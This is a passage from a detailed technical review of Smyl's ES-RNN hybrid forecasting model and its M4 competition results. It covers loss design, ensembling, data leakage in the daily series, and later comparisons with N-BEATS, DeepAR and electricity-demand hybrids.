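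The yearly and weekly networks use attention, in which a layer takes a weighted average of many past states instead of using just one. The weekly network averages up to 52 past states, and a small additional network sets the weights at each step from the current input and the latest state. This could let the weekly network use whichever earlier weeks are most informative when a week is unusual. Attention slowed the calculations considerably and only occasionally gave the best results.

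In every version, a final linear layer converts the LSTM's state, a list of 30 to 50 numbers, into one output for each step of the horizon. The table shows the main settings for point forecasts. Brackets mark separate blocks, and the last three columns are explained below.

| Data | Dilations | Pinball level | Level penalty weight | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | (1, 6), attentive | 0.50 | 0 | best 4 of 5 models |
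| Quarterly | (1, 2), (4, 8) | 0.45 | 80 | two halves |
| Monthly | (1, 3, 6, 12), residual | 0.49 | 50 | two halves |
| Weekly | (1, 52), attentive | 0.47 | 100 | best 3 of 5 models |
| Daily | (1, 3), (7, 14) | 0.49 | 100 | best 4 of 5 models |
| Hourly | (1, 4), (24, 168) | 0.49 | 10 | best 4 of 5 models |

People adapting ES-RNN to other data have no strong reason to copy these architectures exactly. Smyl thinks they were probably overfitted to the backtests, and says that a simpler monthly network with dilations of 1, 3 and 12 would almost certainly have worked well too. State sizes above 30 made little difference to accuracy. For seasonal data, Smyl's rule of thumb was to match one dilation to the length of the seasonal cycle and another roughly to the forecast horizon.

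Smyl held back the values in the last forecast horizon of each series and measured the error on them after every epoch to decide how long to train. He then trained on all the data for the number of epochs that had given the lowest error, usually between 10 and 30. He also shortened very long series, keeping only the last 272 values of a monthly series, because older values added computing time without noticeably improving accuracy.

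### Correcting forecasts that are too high

Smyl first trained the network on plain absolute error because sMAPE and MASE are both rescaled absolute errors and ES-RNN's values are already on a common scale. In backtests, the forecasts were too high on average.

Smyl suspected the logarithm, because the network was trained on errors in the logged values while the competition measured errors in the original units. If the true value is 100, forecasts of 50 and 200 have the same error in logs, about 0.69, although one misses by 50 units and the other by 100. Training in logs therefore penalizes high forecasts too little. This matters only because the network doesn't find the exact median of the logged values. If it did, reversing the logarithm would give the exact median in the original units.

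The remedy was to train on pinball loss at a level slightly below 0.5. At the quarterly setting of 0.45, a forecast that is 0.1 too high has a loss of 0.055 and one that is 0.1 too low has a loss of 0.045, so training pushes the forecasts down a little. The level for each frequency was chosen by backtesting.

The logarithm was probably not the only cause of the bias. In ES-dRNN, Smyl, Dudek and Pełka reversed the logarithm before computing the loss, so the loss was on the ordinary scale, but they still lowered the central level to 0.49 to reduce bias. A forecaster who builds a similar model should check the average error in a backtest before choosing a level, since a correction that suits one collection of series may be wrong for another.

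### The penalty on an unsmooth level

The level should follow a series without its seasonal swings. Nothing in the smoothing formulas ensures this. If training sets $\alpha$ too high, the level jumps with every observation and absorbs part of the seasonal pattern, which then reaches the network as if it were a change in trend. Smyl therefore added a penalty to the loss for a level that changes direction or speed abruptly:

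$$\text{penalty}=\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{t=1}^{n-2}\left(\log\frac{\ell_{t+2}}{\ell_{t+1}}-\log\frac{\ell_{t+1}}{\ell_t}\right)^2.$$

A level that grows by exactly 3% every quarter has no penalty, because its growth rate never changes. A level that goes from 100 to 103 and then to 101 has a squared term of about 0.0024. With $\lambda$ at the quarterly setting of 80, a level that wobbled like this throughout would add about 0.19 to the loss. A typical forecast error of 10% adds only about 0.05, so the penalty pushes strongly towards a smooth level. (Smyl's paper defines the penalty with the series values $y_t$, but it must mean the level, since training cannot change the data.)

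Smyl expected smoothness to be mostly cosmetic but found that it improved accuracy substantially. With smooth inputs, the network concentrated on the trend instead of overfitting leftover seasonal patterns. Smyl wrote that the entry might not have won without the penalty. The paper doesn't compare scores with and without it, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Changing the penalty's weight by 50% made little difference. The penalty applied only to seasonal models, with weights of 50 to 100 for most frequencies and 10 for hourly data.

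### Prediction intervals

For the 95% intervals, Smyl trained separate networks with two outputs per step, the lower and upper bounds. These networks had mostly the same settings as those for the point forecasts but were usually trained for more epochs. Their loss was the interval score without the divisor $D$, again because the values were already on a common scale.

Smyl considered using pinball loss at the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles but preferred to train on the interval score, the formula that the competition would use. The interval score is 40 times the sum of those two losses, so the choice mainly made the level penalty weaker relative to the forecast error.

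The bounds did well in the competition but were too high on average, like the early point forecasts. Outcomes exceeded the upper bound less often than they fell below the lower one. A retailer that stocked up to the upper bound would run out less often than planned but hold too much stock. *ES-dRNN* again corrects for such errors by adjusting the levels used in training. For a 90% interval, it used 0.035 and 0.96 instead of 0.05 and 0.95, because these brought the share of outcomes outside each bound closer to the target. Both adjustments widen the interval, which suggests that the unadjusted intervals were too narrow on that data.

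DeepAR's sample paths provide much more information than a pair of bounds. The newsvendor's 0.75 quantile lies between ES-RNN's median and its upper bound, but ES-RNN doesn't estimate it, so the retailer would have to train another network on pinball loss at 0.75. ES-RNN's point forecasts and intervals also come from separately trained networks, so a point forecast can fall outside its interval.

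The bounds are separate quantiles for each week, so a retailer also cannot use them to find a quantile of total sales over eight weeks, or the probability that demand will exceed a warehouse's capacity at least once. The 2020 survey *Time Series Forecasting With Deep Learning* classes ES-RNN as a non-probabilistic model. That is accurate for its smoothing formulas, which yield a single forecast, but not for the interval networks that Smyl entered in M4.

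A later version, described in *Any-Quantile Probabilistic Forecasting of Short-Term Electricity Demand* (Smyl, Oreshkin and colleagues, 2024), removes one of these limits by giving the network the desired quantile level as an extra input. For each training example, the software draws a level at random and computes the pinball loss at that level. If the levels are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected loss is half the CRPS, so the network learns the whole distribution. A user can then get the 0.75 or 0.99 quantile without retraining. The network still forecasts each hour's quantiles separately, so its forecasts don't give the distribution of total demand over several hours.

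### Three layers of ensembling

Each forecast that Smyl submitted was an average of many. At the simplest level, Smyl averaged the forecasts from the last four or five epochs, because gradient descent keeps changing the weights even late in training.

A second layer averaged over independent runs with different random starting weights. In backtests, accuracy stopped improving after six to nine runs.

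The remaining layer varied the series on which each model trained. For monthly and quarterly data, where computing time was scarce, Smyl split the series at random into two halves at the start of each run and trained a separate model on each half. For the other frequencies, Smyl used an "ensemble of specialists", which works as follows:

1. Create several models, for example five, and assign a random half of the series to each.
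2. Train each model on its own series for one epoch, then measure its error on the training part of every series, including those it did not train on.
3. Rank the models for each series, and assign the series to its best few models, for example the top four.
4. Repeat the training and ranking until the error on the held-back values starts to rise.
5. Forecast each series by averaging its best models.

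A large collection probably contains groups of series that would benefit from different models, but nobody knows in advance what the groups are. Ranking models by their errors forms the groups automatically. This assumes that a model that fits the past of a series well will also forecast it well, which may fail for an overfitted model because its errors on the training data would be misleadingly small.

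In earlier work on M3's monthly data, the method improved accuracy by about 3%, but Smyl describes the gain as unstable. For M4, Smyl compared it with the simpler method only on yearly data and assumed it would help on daily, weekly and hourly data. When the best four of five models are chosen for each series, each model trains on 80% of the series on average. The models then have little room to specialise, and the main effect may be to drop the worst model for each series.

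With all three layers, a yearly forecast is an average of roughly 100 to 180 individual forecasts, and a monthly one is an average of 24 to 45. A retailer that wants this accuracy has to train and maintain dozens of networks. Later reimplementations provide evidence on how much accuracy a single network would lose.

### Weak results on daily and weekly data

ES-RNN did best on yearly, quarterly and monthly data. Smyl had concentrated on these three groups because they made up 95% of the competition. Later work showed that this was only one of the reasons the model's daily and weekly forecasts were less accurate than they could have been.

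Smyl found that the smoothing coefficients were still changing in the last epochs, so training had ended before they reached good values. This is probably because the shared weights are adjusted on every series, while each $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is adjusted only on its own series and so receives far fewer corrections per epoch. Smyl then set the coefficients' learning rate to three times the network's, and they changed quickly and levelled off. According to Smyl, this brought accuracy on daily and weekly data up to that of the best benchmarks, although the paper reports no scores.

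Users of later software have to make this change themselves. In Autonlab's example for yearly data, the learning rate of the per-series parameters is 0.8 times the main rate, which is lower than both Smyl's original setting and the improved one. A retailer with weekly sales should try a multiplier of about 3 and check that the coefficients settle before training ends.

*ES-dRNN* avoids the problem in a different way. The shared network outputs corrections to the smoothing coefficients at every step:

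$$\alpha_{t+1}=\text{sigmoid}(I_\alpha+\Delta\alpha_t),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\text{sigmoid}(I_\beta+\Delta\beta_t).$$

The starting values $I_\alpha$ and $I_\beta$ are the same for every series. Smyl, Dudek and Pełka set them to −3.5 and 0.3, which correspond to an $\alpha$ of about 0.03 and a $\beta$ of about 0.57. The level therefore moves slowly by default while the seasonal factors adapt quickly, and the network can raise $\alpha$ after a sudden change in demand. Because the series no longer have their own smoothing coefficients, the network learns from all the series how to set them, and the coefficients can now vary over a series's history.

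### Faster versions and whether they match the original

Smyl's C++ programs ran on ordinary processors and trained slowly because they handled the series one at a time, as each had its own parameters. *Fast ES-RNN* (2019), by Redd and colleagues, reorganised the calculations so that a graphics processor could update many series at once. Training became up to 322 times faster on quarterly data and up to 113 times faster on monthly data, depending on how many series the processor handled together.

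Redd and colleagues describe their accuracy as similar to that of the original entry, but their average errors cover a different set of series because they dropped all those with fewer than 72 values, which is 18 years of quarterly data. They also left out the attention mechanism and the level penalty that Smyl considered very important. Their work shows that ES-RNN can train quickly, but not whether the fast version would have matched Smyl's scores on the full competition data.

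Autonlab's version gives a better indication because it includes the level penalty but leaves out the ensembling. On yearly data its OWA was 0.785, close to the original's 0.778. The gaps were larger on quarterly data (0.879 against 0.847) and monthly data (0.872 against 0.836), where the error was about 4% higher. Some of this may come from other differences in settings, so 4% is only a rough guide to the value of ensembling. Autonlab also lists results for hourly, weekly and daily data, but it compares all three with a single figure for Smyl, 0.920, which cannot be the separate score for each.

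Nixtla (2021) got a similar result on yearly data with a version that used no ensemble and replaced the LSTM with a GRU, a simpler recurrent cell. After 15 epochs on an ordinary processor, its OWA was 0.783. Its sMAPE was slightly worse than the original's (13.35% against 13.18%) and its MASE slightly better (2.975 against 2.980). A single network is therefore a reasonable first trial for non-seasonal series. For seasonal data, a forecaster should also test an average of several runs before concluding that the method does not work.

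## What the M4 competition tested and found

ES-RNN owes its reputation to M4, where it competed with dozens of other methods on the same 100,000 series.

### What the contestants had to forecast

Spyros Makridakis and the other organisers drew the series at random from a database of 900,000 in December 2017 and ran the competition from January to May 2018.

| Frequency | Series | Steps to forecast | Shortest history |
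|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 6 | 13 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 8 | 16 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 18 | 42 |
| Weekly | 359 | 13 | 80 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 14 | 93 |
| Hourly | 414 | 48 | 700 |

A full entry contained about 1.28 million forecasts. The series came without dates or explanatory variables, so M4 tested how well a method could extrapolate from past values alone.

Of 248 participants, 50 submitted forecasts for every series, according to the University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far-reaching contributions*. The organisers added 10 benchmarks, for a total of 60 methods, though some of their later papers give slightly different counts. Only 18 submissions included prediction intervals. The benchmark to beat was Comb, the plain average of simple, Holt and damped exponential smoothing.

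The organisers, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, registered ten predictions two and a half months before the competition ended, and describe them in *Predicting/hypothesizing the findings of the M4 Competition* (2020). One was that machine learning methods would generally be no more accurate than statistical ones, so the organisers did not form that conclusion in hindsight.

### The ranking of point forecasts

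Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) reported in *The M4 Competition* that ES-RNN beat Comb by 9.4% on sMAPE and 8.6% on OWA. The table shows the top eight entries. The running times come from Agathangelou and colleagues, who reran seven of the top ten entries on a server with 16 virtual processors.

| Rank | Entry | Method | sMAPE gain over Comb | OWA gain over Comb | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
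| 1 | Smyl | ES-RNN | 9.4% | 8.6% | 55 hours |
| 2 | Montero-Manso | Combination with learned weights | 6.6% | 6.7% | 213 hours |
| 3 | Pawlikowski | Combination weighted by past accuracy | 5.7% | 6.3% | 308 hours |
| 4 | Jaganathan | Combination chosen by past accuracy | 6.8% | 6.2% | not rerun |
| 5 | Fiorucci | Weighted Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA | 5.7% | 6.1% | not rerun |
| 6 | Petropoulos | Median of four methods | 5.3% | 5.6% | 19 hours |
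| 7 | Shaub | Simple average including ARIMA and Theta | 4.3% | 4.2% | 83 hours |
| 8 | Legaki | Theta on transformed data | 4.5% | 4.1% | 40 minutes |

ES-RNN had an sMAPE of 11.4% and Comb about 12.6%. For an item that sells around 100 units a week, that means missing by roughly 11.4 units instead of 12.6. ES-RNN led the runner-up by about 2 percentage points on OWA, while the next five entries were within 1.1 points of each other. On sMAPE alone, the fourth-placed entry would have come second.

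Only 17 submissions matched or beat Comb. In their concluding paper, *The M4 competition*, Makridakis and Petropoulos (2020) count 16 that were strictly better, with an average sMAPE improvement of 4.5%.

The six pure machine learning entries finished 23rd, 37th, 38th, 48th, 54th and 57th out of 60. None beat Comb, and only one beat Naive2.

The *International Journal of Forecasting* printed a two-page erratum to the 2018 results paper in 2021. Mallona (2026), in *M4 forecasting competition*, independently recalculated the winner's scores from the submitted forecasts and the actual outcomes, and matched the published sMAPE of 11.374 and MASE of 1.536. The recalculation covered point forecasts but not prediction intervals.

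### The runner-up

The second-placed method, FFORMA, combines about nine existing forecasting models, mostly statistical, and learns how much weight to give each one on a given series. *FFORMA* (Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) describes two phases.

In the first, they calculate features of many series, such as the strength of the trend or the seasonal pattern, and record how well each method forecasts a held-back part of every series. They then train a model of boosted decision trees to turn a series' features into a set of weights, choosing the trees so that the weighted combinations have a low average error. In the second phase, the trained model computes weights for a new series from its features $f$, and the forecast is

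$$\hat y_{t+k}=\sum_{j} w_j(f)\,\hat y^{(j)}_{t+k},$$

where $\hat y^{(j)}$ is the forecast from method $j$ and the weights add up to 1. If three methods forecast 100, 110 and 120 units and have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the combined forecast is 105.

An earlier version of FFORMA, from the same research group, picked a single method for each series. FFORMA can nearly do the same by giving one method almost all the weight, or it can spread the weight when no method stands out.

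FFORMA's choice of features and methods leaves room for improvement. Ankile and Krange (2022), in *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation*, generated the features automatically, used a more diverse set of methods, and significantly outperformed FFORMA on the M4 data. By then the outcomes had been public for more than three years, which gave them an advantage over the original contestants.

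### Results by frequency

ES-RNN did much better on yearly, quarterly and monthly data than on the other three frequencies, where its combined OWA was 0.920.

Specialised entries won two of those three frequencies. The editorial *The M4 competition* (Petropoulos and Makridakis, 2020) lists an entry from the University of Oxford as the winner on hourly data. The Oxford entry averages an autoregression with a damped estimate of growth and then recalibrates the result. The commercial program Forecast Pro won on weekly data, where its developers also reviewed the automatic forecasts and revised those that looked inadequate. Weekly data are closest to the retailer's problem, but with 359 series they had almost no influence on the overall ranking.

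Every method performed poorly on daily data. Comb's OWA was 0.979, barely better than the score for repeating the last value. Agathangelou and colleagues found that the top ten entries made very similar errors on daily series, with correlations of at least 0.8 between every pair.

They also looked at the series on which each method did worst. For quarterly data, the same three series ranked worst, second worst and third worst for all ten methods. Many of the hardest series had short histories or changed abruptly just as the test period began, and a better model can do little about a change that the history gives no sign of.

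### Running times

The times in the table are for 100,000 series and include training. Comb took 41 minutes on the same server. The eighth-placed entry was just as fast and achieved about half of ES-RNN's gain, the best trade-off between accuracy and running time among the methods Agathangelou and colleagues timed. The third-placed entry took the longest partly because it used only one processor core.

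The running times measured by the competition itself were longer. SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020) cites 12 seconds for the naive method, and 6 and 32 days for the top two entries. Hardware explains at least some of the gap, so these figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

Some statistical methods were also slow. Nikolopoulos, Thomakos and colleagues (2020) report in *On the M4.0 forecasting competition* that, on an eight-core cloud server, Theta took 13 minutes, automatic exponential smoothing about 15 hours and automatic ARIMA about 50 hours. They note that a major retailer might have a few hours each night to forecast 100,000 to 150,000 items. ES-RNN could not retrain from scratch in that time on the server that Agathangelou and colleagues used. But if its running time is proportional to the number of series, ES-RNN would take under three hours for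 the retailer with 5,000 items, compared with about two minutes for Comb.

### Prediction intervals

The top two entries in the main ranking also produced the two best sets of 95% intervals. ES-RNN's intervals contained 94.8% of outcomes and FFORMA's contained 96.0%. The organisers knew of no earlier methods that had estimated uncertainty so accurately. Most entries were overconfident, as classical methods had been in earlier competitions. On yearly data, the average method's intervals contained only 80% of outcomes.

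However, overall coverage can be close to 95% because errors cancel out. If a method covered 90% of outcomes on yearly series and 96.5% on all the others, its average over the 100,000 series would still be 95%. Someone using it to plan five years ahead would see outcomes fall outside the intervals twice as often as expected. Errors at the two ends of an interval can also cancel out. ES-RNN's intervals covered 94.8% of outcomes overall, even though their bounds were too high on average.

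M4 also cannot show whether the intervals were well calibrated for any particular series. A yearly series had six test values, and perfectly calibrated 95% intervals would miss 0.3 of them on average, so calibration can be measured only across large groups of series.

### Whether M4 shows that hybrids are better

The organisers Makridakis and Petropoulos write that M4 established hybrids of statistical and machine learning methods as an even more accurate form of combination. The ranking is consistent with this, since they class the top two entries as hybrids and the pure machine learning entries did badly. But there were only two such hybrids, and they have little in common. ES-RNN puts smoothing formulas inside a network, while FFORMA uses decision trees to weight other methods' forecasts.

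ES-RNN also differed from its rivals in several ways besides being a hybrid, and any of these could account for part of its lead:

- **Training across series.** Petropoulos and Makridakis note that both of the top two entries used information from many series to improve the forecast of each one. FFORMA beat the third-placed entry, which weighted methods by their past accuracy, by only 0.4 percentage points on OWA. Learning weights across series therefore may not add much, but sharing a whole network could add more.
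- **Ensembling.** Five different combinations took second to sixth place, and Nikolopoulos and colleagues count 15 combinations in the top 25. ES-RNN was itself a large ensemble.
- **The training objective.** Smyl matched the losses to the competition's measures and added the penalty on an unsmooth level.

Autonlab's later version of ES-RNN left out ensembling, so it gives a rough estimate of how much ensembling helped. Weighted by the number of series, that version's yearly, quarterly and monthly scores are about 3% worse than the original's. An error 3% higher would have cut ES-RNN's lead over Comb from 8.6% to about 5.5%, close to the sixth-placed entry's. ES-RNN would not have won, but the hybrid design would still look good because a single network would be matching combinations of several methods.

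The forecasters' skill also affected the results. Smyl had already won a forecasting competition with recurrent networks, and the runner-up team included some of the best-known researchers in the field. Makridakis and Petropoulos name a new generation of full-time forecasters as the most important reason for the improvement in accuracy. Nobody entered the same network with and without the smoothing formulas, so M4 did not separate the effect of the formulas from the skill of the people using them.

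The poor results of pure machine learning are just as hard to interpret. Fildes (2020), in *Learning from Forecasting Competitions*, points out that these methods depend heavily on how the data is prepared, and that M4 required contestants to apply them automatically to a huge, mixed collection of series. The six entries are also a small sample of what such methods can do. The division between statistical and machine learning methods is debatable as well. Fildes counts ES-RNN as machine learning, which would mean that a machine learning method won the competition. A discussion paper from Amazon in the same journal issue argued that there is no major methodological distinction between the two groups.

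DeepAR does not seem to have taken part. It is not among the top ten entries, and the editorial mentions its developers only in connection with that discussion paper. Nikolopoulos and colleagues mention that M4 attracted the attention of Uber, Amazon and Microsoft, though not all of them formally entered. M4 therefore provides no direct evidence on whether ES-RNN is more accurate than DeepAR. DeepAR would also have lacked the dates and covariates that it normally uses.

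### Duplicated and leaking data

A team of 24 students and one instructor at the University of Tartu came second on daily data largely by finding near-copies among the series. Ingel, Shahroudi and colleagues (2020), in *Correlated daily time series and forecasting in the M4 competition*, call their method the correlator. It works as follows:

1. Take the last 14 days of the series to be forecast.
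2. Search all the daily series for a 14-day stretch with a correlation of at least 0.9999 that has at least 14 more days of data after it.
3. Rescale those next 14 days to the level and spread of the first series, and use them as the forecast.

Suppose the matching stretch has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and the series to be forecast has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 20. If the next value after the match is 60, two standard deviations above the match's mean, the forecast is 240. The team also rejected matches that would make the forecast much more variable than the recent data.

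In real business data, matches this close should be very rare. In M4, the correlator found them for 518 of the 4,227 daily series, and its OWA on those was 0.092, or less than a tenth of the naive method's error. This reduced the team's OWA on all daily data from 0.995 to 0.903. (The version that they submitted had two bugs and scored 0.930.)

One cause was leakage, since a match could come from a later period than the one being forecast. Contestants could not check for this because the organisers published the starting dates only after the competition. But Ingel and colleagues found that only 26% of the matches used future data. When they allowed only past data, the OWA rose to 0.917, so most of the gain remained.

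The rest probably came from faults in the underlying databases. After the competition, the team found long stretches of near-perfect correlation in 1,004 daily series, almost a quarter of all the daily series. Some series repeated themselves. One series, cut into three pieces and rearranged, matched another almost exactly. Others matched only when shifted in time, although their recorded start dates were the same, which suggests that some of the dates were wrong.

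These faults undermine the daily results much more than the overall ranking. The correlator found usable matches in only about 2% of yearly, quarterly and monthly series. A global model could in principle also learn from near-copies, but ES-RNN's weak performance on daily data does not suggest that it did. Ingel and colleagues recommend that future competitions publish starting dates so that contestants can avoid using data from the future.

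### Weighting and statistical significance

The official ranking depends almost entirely on yearly, quarterly and monthly series. When Mallona gave all six frequencies equal weight, Pawlikowski's entry, officially third, came first, FFORMA second and ES-RNN third. Removing the hourly data changed this ranking more than removing any other frequency did.

Equal weighting is also flawed, because each weekly series then counts as much as 134 monthly ones. Neither ranking suits everyone. A company that forecasts monthly sales can reasonably use the official result, but a company with hourly data should look at the hourly scores.

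The organisers also tested whether the differences between entries were statistically significant, by ranking the methods on every series and comparing their average ranks. The top five entries did not differ significantly on this test. ES-RNN still had a clear lead in average error, which is possible because ranks ignore the size of each win. A method that does slightly worse than another on 60 series and much better on 40 can have a lower average error but a worse average rank. Average error is the more useful guide for a retailer, because large errors usually cost more than small ones.

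Petropoulos found that a simple median of the top six entries' forecasts had a significantly better average rank than any single entry, though it only matched those six on the competition's own accuracy measures. Anyone choosing a method based on M4 therefore has good reason to try combining several of the leading ones.

### Whether the data resembled real business problems

Brundage (2019), in *The M4 Forecasting Competition*, praised the competition but saw differences between its data and practitioners' forecasting problems. In an example from Fildes, automatic exponential smoothing had an sMAPE of 1.7% on a group of M4's daily series, but 11.1% on daily data from retailers. Its one-day-ahead advantage over a seasonal naive forecast was 15% in M4 and around 27% on the retail data.

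Nikolopoulos and colleagues object that M4 had no intermittent series, in which demand is zero in many periods. They estimate that spare parts with such demand make up 60% of any inventory. M4's results therefore don't show how well methods forecast demand for these parts. They also criticise the use of anonymous series, and would prefer contests in which participants know the products and submit new forecasts every two or three months.

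The organisers reply that no competition can fully represent reality. Petropoulos and Makridakis compare competitions to laboratory experiments, which can show what affects accuracy without reproducing every condition a forecaster faces. This is a fair defence of M4 as research, but it does not justify applying the ranking directly to a particular business.

Fildes recommends that each organisation run a competition on its own data and use M4 to decide which methods to include. On that basis, the retailer should test ES-RNN, a combination of statistical methods, and Comb. It should also test DeepAR, because of Amazon's tests on its own sales data rather than anything in M4.

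## How the hybrid result fared in later tests

M4 did not show whether ES-RNN needed its exponential smoothing formulas, because nobody entered the same network without them. Researchers have since compared ES-RNN with a purely neural model on the same data, and tested several forecasting methods with and without a smoothing component.

### N-BEATS, a purely neural model

A year after M4 ended, Oreshkin and colleagues set out to challenge the organisers' conclusion that hybrids and combinations were the way forward. Their model, N-BEATS, has no smoothing formulas, no seasonal adjustment and no recurrent layers. It is a stack of blocks, each of which is a small feed-forward network. A block receives a window of past values and produces both a forecast and a reconstruction of the window, called a backcast. The next block receives only what the backcast missed, and the final forecast is the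 sum of the blocks' forecasts:

$$x_{\ell+1}=x_\ell-\hat x_\ell,\qquad \hat y=\sum_\ell \hat y_\ell.$$

$x_\ell$ is the input to block $\ell$, $\hat x_\ell$ its backcast and $\hat y_\ell$ its forecast. Suppose an item's sales over four months were 100, 110, 120 and 130. The first block might reconstruct them as a flat 115 and forecast 115 for the next month. The second block then receives the differences, −15, −5, 5 and 15, and might continue their upward trend and forecast 25, for a total forecast of 140.

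In the generic version of N-BEATS, training determines what shapes the blocks can produce. A second version restricts some blocks to smooth trend curves and the others to repeating waves, so a forecaster can see the trend and the seasonal pattern separately. The table gives OWA on the M4 data; lower values are better.

| Data | ES-RNN | N-BEATS, generic | N-BEATS, trend and season | N-BEATS, both combined |
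|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.778 | 0.765 | 0.758 | 0.758 |
| Quarterly | 0.847 | 0.800 | 0.807 | 0.800 |
| Monthly | 0.836 | 0.820 | 0.824 | 0.819 |
| Other | 0.920 | 0.822 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| All | 0.821 | 0.797 | 0.798 | 0.795 |

The combined model's OWA is 3% lower than ES-RNN's, a bigger gap than the one between first and second place in M4. When Oreshkin and colleagues split the series into 31 groups by frequency and domain, N-BEATS had a significantly lower sMAPE in 18 of them. ES-RNN was significantly better in only one, but that group contained 10,975 monthly microeconomic series.

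The accuracy of N-BEATS depended on how its blocks were connected, not on its being purely neural. In a test with ensembles of 18 networks, Oreshkin and colleagues changed these connections while keeping the number of weights the same. The intact generic model had an OWA of 0.803. When every block received the original window instead of the remainder, the OWA rose to 0.822, about the same as ES-RNN's. Removing both the subtraction and the summing left an ordinary deep feed-forward network, whose OWA of 1.030 was worse than the naive benchmark's.

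In the same test, restricting the ordinary deep network to trend and seasonal shapes improved its OWA from 1.030 to 0.922, but the same restriction improved the intact model only from 0.803 to 0.800. The results suggest that built-in statistical structure can partly make up for a poor network design but adds little to a good one. However, the restricted networks also shared weights between blocks, so the shapes may not account for the whole improvement. A network restricted in this way is also hard to classify as either statistical or machine learning, a division that *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues, 2022) disputes.

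The main N-BEATS results come from an ensemble of 180 networks, which combines three training losses, six window lengths and ten random starts. The ensemble's size does not explain its lead over ES-RNN, because both versions of N-BEATS still beat ES-RNN with only 18 networks, fewer than the number of forecasts ES-RNN averaged. Training one network for all of M4 takes between 30 minutes and 2 hours on a graphics processor, so the full ensemble would need roughly 90 to 360 hours and the smaller one 9 to 36.

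A more serious problem for the comparison is that Smyl had to submit forecasts before anyone outside the organising team knew the outcomes, while Oreshkin and colleagues worked with outcomes that were already public. They followed a sound procedure, choosing their settings on the last part of each training series and using the test values only for the final scores. But researchers who can see test scores, unlike competition entrants, may keep working on a design until it wins, even if they never tune a setting on the test data.

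Results on other data make it less likely that N-BEATS was merely fitted to M4. With the same architecture, it had an sMAPE of 12.37% on M3, compared with 12.71% for the best earlier method. On 1,311 tourism series, its average percentage error was 18.52%, compared with 19.35% for the best entry in an earlier competition. The outcomes for M3 and the tourism series were also public, so the 3% lead on M4 might have been smaller in a blind contest. Even so, N-BEATS shows that a model can match ES-RNN's accuracy on M4 without exponential smoothing. But it produces only point forecasts, so it can't replace ES-RNN's prediction intervals.

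### DeepAR on M4 and M3 data

DeepAR also has no smoothing component, but its first published results on M4 were much weaker. *GluonTS* (2019), which introduced Amazon's open-source forecasting toolkit of that name, compared DeepAR with automatic ARIMA and automatic exponential smoothing. The scores below are a scaled CRPS, calculated from the nine quantiles between 0.1 and 0.9.

| M4 data | DeepAR | ARIMA | Exponential smoothing |
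|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 0.135 | 0.097 | 0.099 |
| Quarterly | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.078 |
| Weekly | 0.072 | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| Daily | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Hourly | 0.034 | 0.040 | 0.044 |

On M4, DeepAR compared favourably with the classical methods only on the hourly data, where its error was 15% lower than ARIMA's. On the monthly data, its error was 39% higher than ARIMA's. The paper nevertheless describes its neural models as comparing favourably with the classical methods.

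Part of the reason may be that DeepAR had too little training. It used the same settings for every data set, with 5,000 updates of 32 training windows each, or 160,000 windows in total. That is about three windows for each of the 48,000 monthly series, compared with nearly 400 for each hourly series. But each weekly series had even more windows than each hourly one, and DeepAR's error on the weekly series was still 44% higher than ARIMA's.

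The mixture of series probably also mattered. Smyl had found that networks trained across many series tend to average their responses too much, and the other global networks in the test had similar trouble on monthly data, where a transformer scored 0.134 and a convolutional network 0.126. Hourly series are long and have strong daily patterns, and this version of DeepAR receives the value from 24 hours earlier as an input.

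These results don't show how well DeepAR can do on such data when carefully tuned. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, tested it on the 3,003 series of M3 using the same toolkit, but searched for good settings, trying between one and nine layers and up to 512 cells per layer. They then trained 50 DeepAR networks and took the median of their forecasts. They did the same for three other kinds of network and also combined the forecasts of all 200 networks.

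Combinations of deep networks were more accurate than most standard statistical and machine learning methods, especially on monthly series and at long horizons, but they took far more computing time. Makridakis and colleagues concede that M4 had not really tested deep learning. They write that no participant used a deep learning model, apparently not counting ES-RNN's LSTM layers, and that suitable software was not yet available when they began their earlier comparisons.

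DeepAR's accuracy on mixed collections therefore seems to depend heavily on tuning and ensembling. A retailer that runs a single network with default settings on short monthly series may well find that exponential smoothing does better.

### Adding and removing exponential smoothing in electricity forecasts

Studies of electricity demand give more direct evidence, because they compare some models with and without a smoothing component. Smyl co-authored both of the main studies, so they are not independent checks of the hybrid design.

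The first, *A Hybrid Residual Dilated LSTM end Exponential Smoothing Model*, applies ES-RNN's monthly design to electricity demand in 35 European countries. The task was to forecast all 12 months of 2014 from histories of 5 to 24 years. The model keeps the level and seasonal formulas, the four LSTM layers and the penalty on an unsmooth level, and each final forecast is the average of 45 forecasts.

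The hybrid's mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) was 4.48%, compared with 6.11% for an ordinary LSTM. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of smoothing because the ordinary LSTM used default settings apart from its size, and it neither removed the seasonal pattern nor averaged the forecasts of several networks.

A better test is the comparison with six simpler baseline methods, which forecast the shape of the coming year from earlier years. Each had a second version that used exponential smoothing to forecast the year's average demand and how widely demand would vary around it. The table gives the MAPE of both versions.

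| Method | Without smoothing | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 4.99% | 4.47% |
| Fuzzy neighbourhood | 4.88% | 4.40% |
| Kernel regression | 5.00% | 4.37% |
| General regression network | 5.01% | 4.38% |
| Feed-forward network | 5.27% | 4.80% |
| Neuro-fuzzy system | 6.18% | 6.32% |

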